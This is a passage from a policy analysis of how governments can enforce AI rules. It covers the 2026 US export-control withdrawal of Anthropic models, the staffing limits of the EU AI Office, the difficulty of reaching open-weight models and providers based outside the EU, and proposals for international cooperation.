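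### The June withdrawal in the United States

The US government acted much faster. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

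The case shows that a government can take a frontier model out of use within days if the developer controls access to it. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so customers had no copies to keep using. California's suspension of Cruise worked for the same reason. Threatening the product also worked without a long dispute over a fine, as it had when regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel cars.

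The legal basis is much less certain. Export controls restrict transfers of goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign nationals, and they contain no standard for how safe a model must be before Americans may use it. An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer's compliance with an order doesn't show that a court would have upheld it, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge one in court.

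The withdrawal also doesn't show that the government could verify anything about the models, since an authority can stop a safe model as quickly as a dangerous one. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which requirement the models had failed on 12 June, or whether they met it on 1 July. Without a published standard, other developers can't learn from the case what they need to change.

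### Who does the checking

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

A unit of forty people can do about 480 person-months a year. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on a single document, without testing the model. If ten developers each released six models a year, reviewing one safety case per model at that depth would take 240 person-months, or half the unit's time. That would leave the other half for investigations, the unit's own tests and any court cases. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but makes this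 subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee a number of staff.

National authorities are further behind. Brinsa found that the Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September 2026, showed no designated authority for several member states. This already matters for the rules on banned practices and transparency, because a victim in one of those countries may have nobody to complain to.

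Even established authorities seem to see only part of the market for ordinary products. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, carried 4,137 alerts in 2024, then the most since it began in 2003. As with medical-device recalls, a high total may reflect vigilant authorities rather than more dangerous products. It also doesn't show how many inspections found nothing or how many of the firms had offended before. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the probability of detection, on which deterrence depends. AI authorities could avoid this problem by publishing how many systems they test, how they select them and how often the same provider fails again.

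### Where the powers run out

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control the copies people download. An order to remove the files would not affect existing copies, and anyone who has one could remove its safeguards with a little more training. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

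An authority can still act against a company in the EU that runs such a model in a high-risk agent, because that company is a deployer and may have become the system's provider. But the authority has to find the agent first. A program running inside a company's own network has no public website to inspect, and most private deployers don't have to register the high-risk systems they use. Someone who runs an agent at home for personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

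The Act is also hard to enforce against providers with no office, staff or money in the EU. It applies to them if they sell there, and they generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. The authority can write to the representative, but there may be nothing to seize. Clearview AI, for example, is an American company with no establishment in the EU that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it tens of millions of euros in total. The company disputes that EU law applies to it, and the Dutch authority said in 2024 that the earlier fines had not changed its behaviour.

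If an authority cannot collect a fine, it can try to cut off access. EU market surveillance law lets it require internet companies to block a website if no other effective means can remove a serious risk. Blocking works reasonably well against a commercial service that needs ordinary European customers, but badly against a determined user who connects through another country. It has no effect on a model already stored on the user's own computer.

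Several proposals would extend this reach, but each has drawbacks. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). A resident team could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never appear in reports. However, the AI Office can't enter premises outside the EU, so American laboratories would have to agree. Placing even three people in each of ten laboratories would also take up most of the safety unit. Residents might become too close to their hosts, as some factory auditors seem to have done.

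Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because providers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. This would help an authority compare developers that use the same word for different things. But New York City's hiring law shows that disclosure may achieve little when no result counts as a failure. The taxonomy would therefore be more useful if regulators later turned some of the choices into minimum requirements.

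The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. Such checks would address the weakness in the Commission's current questions more directly, but they require experts whom the developers also want to hire, and they would still miss a model that a developer has not disclosed.

Only controls applied before publication can reliably reach every copy of a downloadable model. Lawmakers could require outside tests before a developer releases the weights of a highly capable model, since a mistake may be impossible to correct afterwards. Supporters of open release object that published weights let independent researchers find faults and let small firms avoid depending on a few large suppliers. A European rule also would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model. Lawmakers could also require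 cloud companies to shut down dangerous agents, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done for large training and computing jobs. This would reach some self-hosted copies, but it would miss agents small enough to run on computers in an office, and cloud companies would have to learn more about what their customers do.

Under EU medical-device law, if a foreign manufacturer breaks its duties, its EU representative shares its liability for defective devices. Lawmakers could similarly make the representatives of foreign AI providers liable for fines, which would give authorities someone to collect from. Representatives would charge more or refuse risky clients, which might keep out some honest small firms along with the bad ones. The change would not affect a provider that never appoints a representative.

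One authority's order would take effect where the provider operates only if governments cooperated. The open letter supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Such a body would need the participation of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has so far failed to persuade President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in the new Congress after the November elections, but said it would take time.
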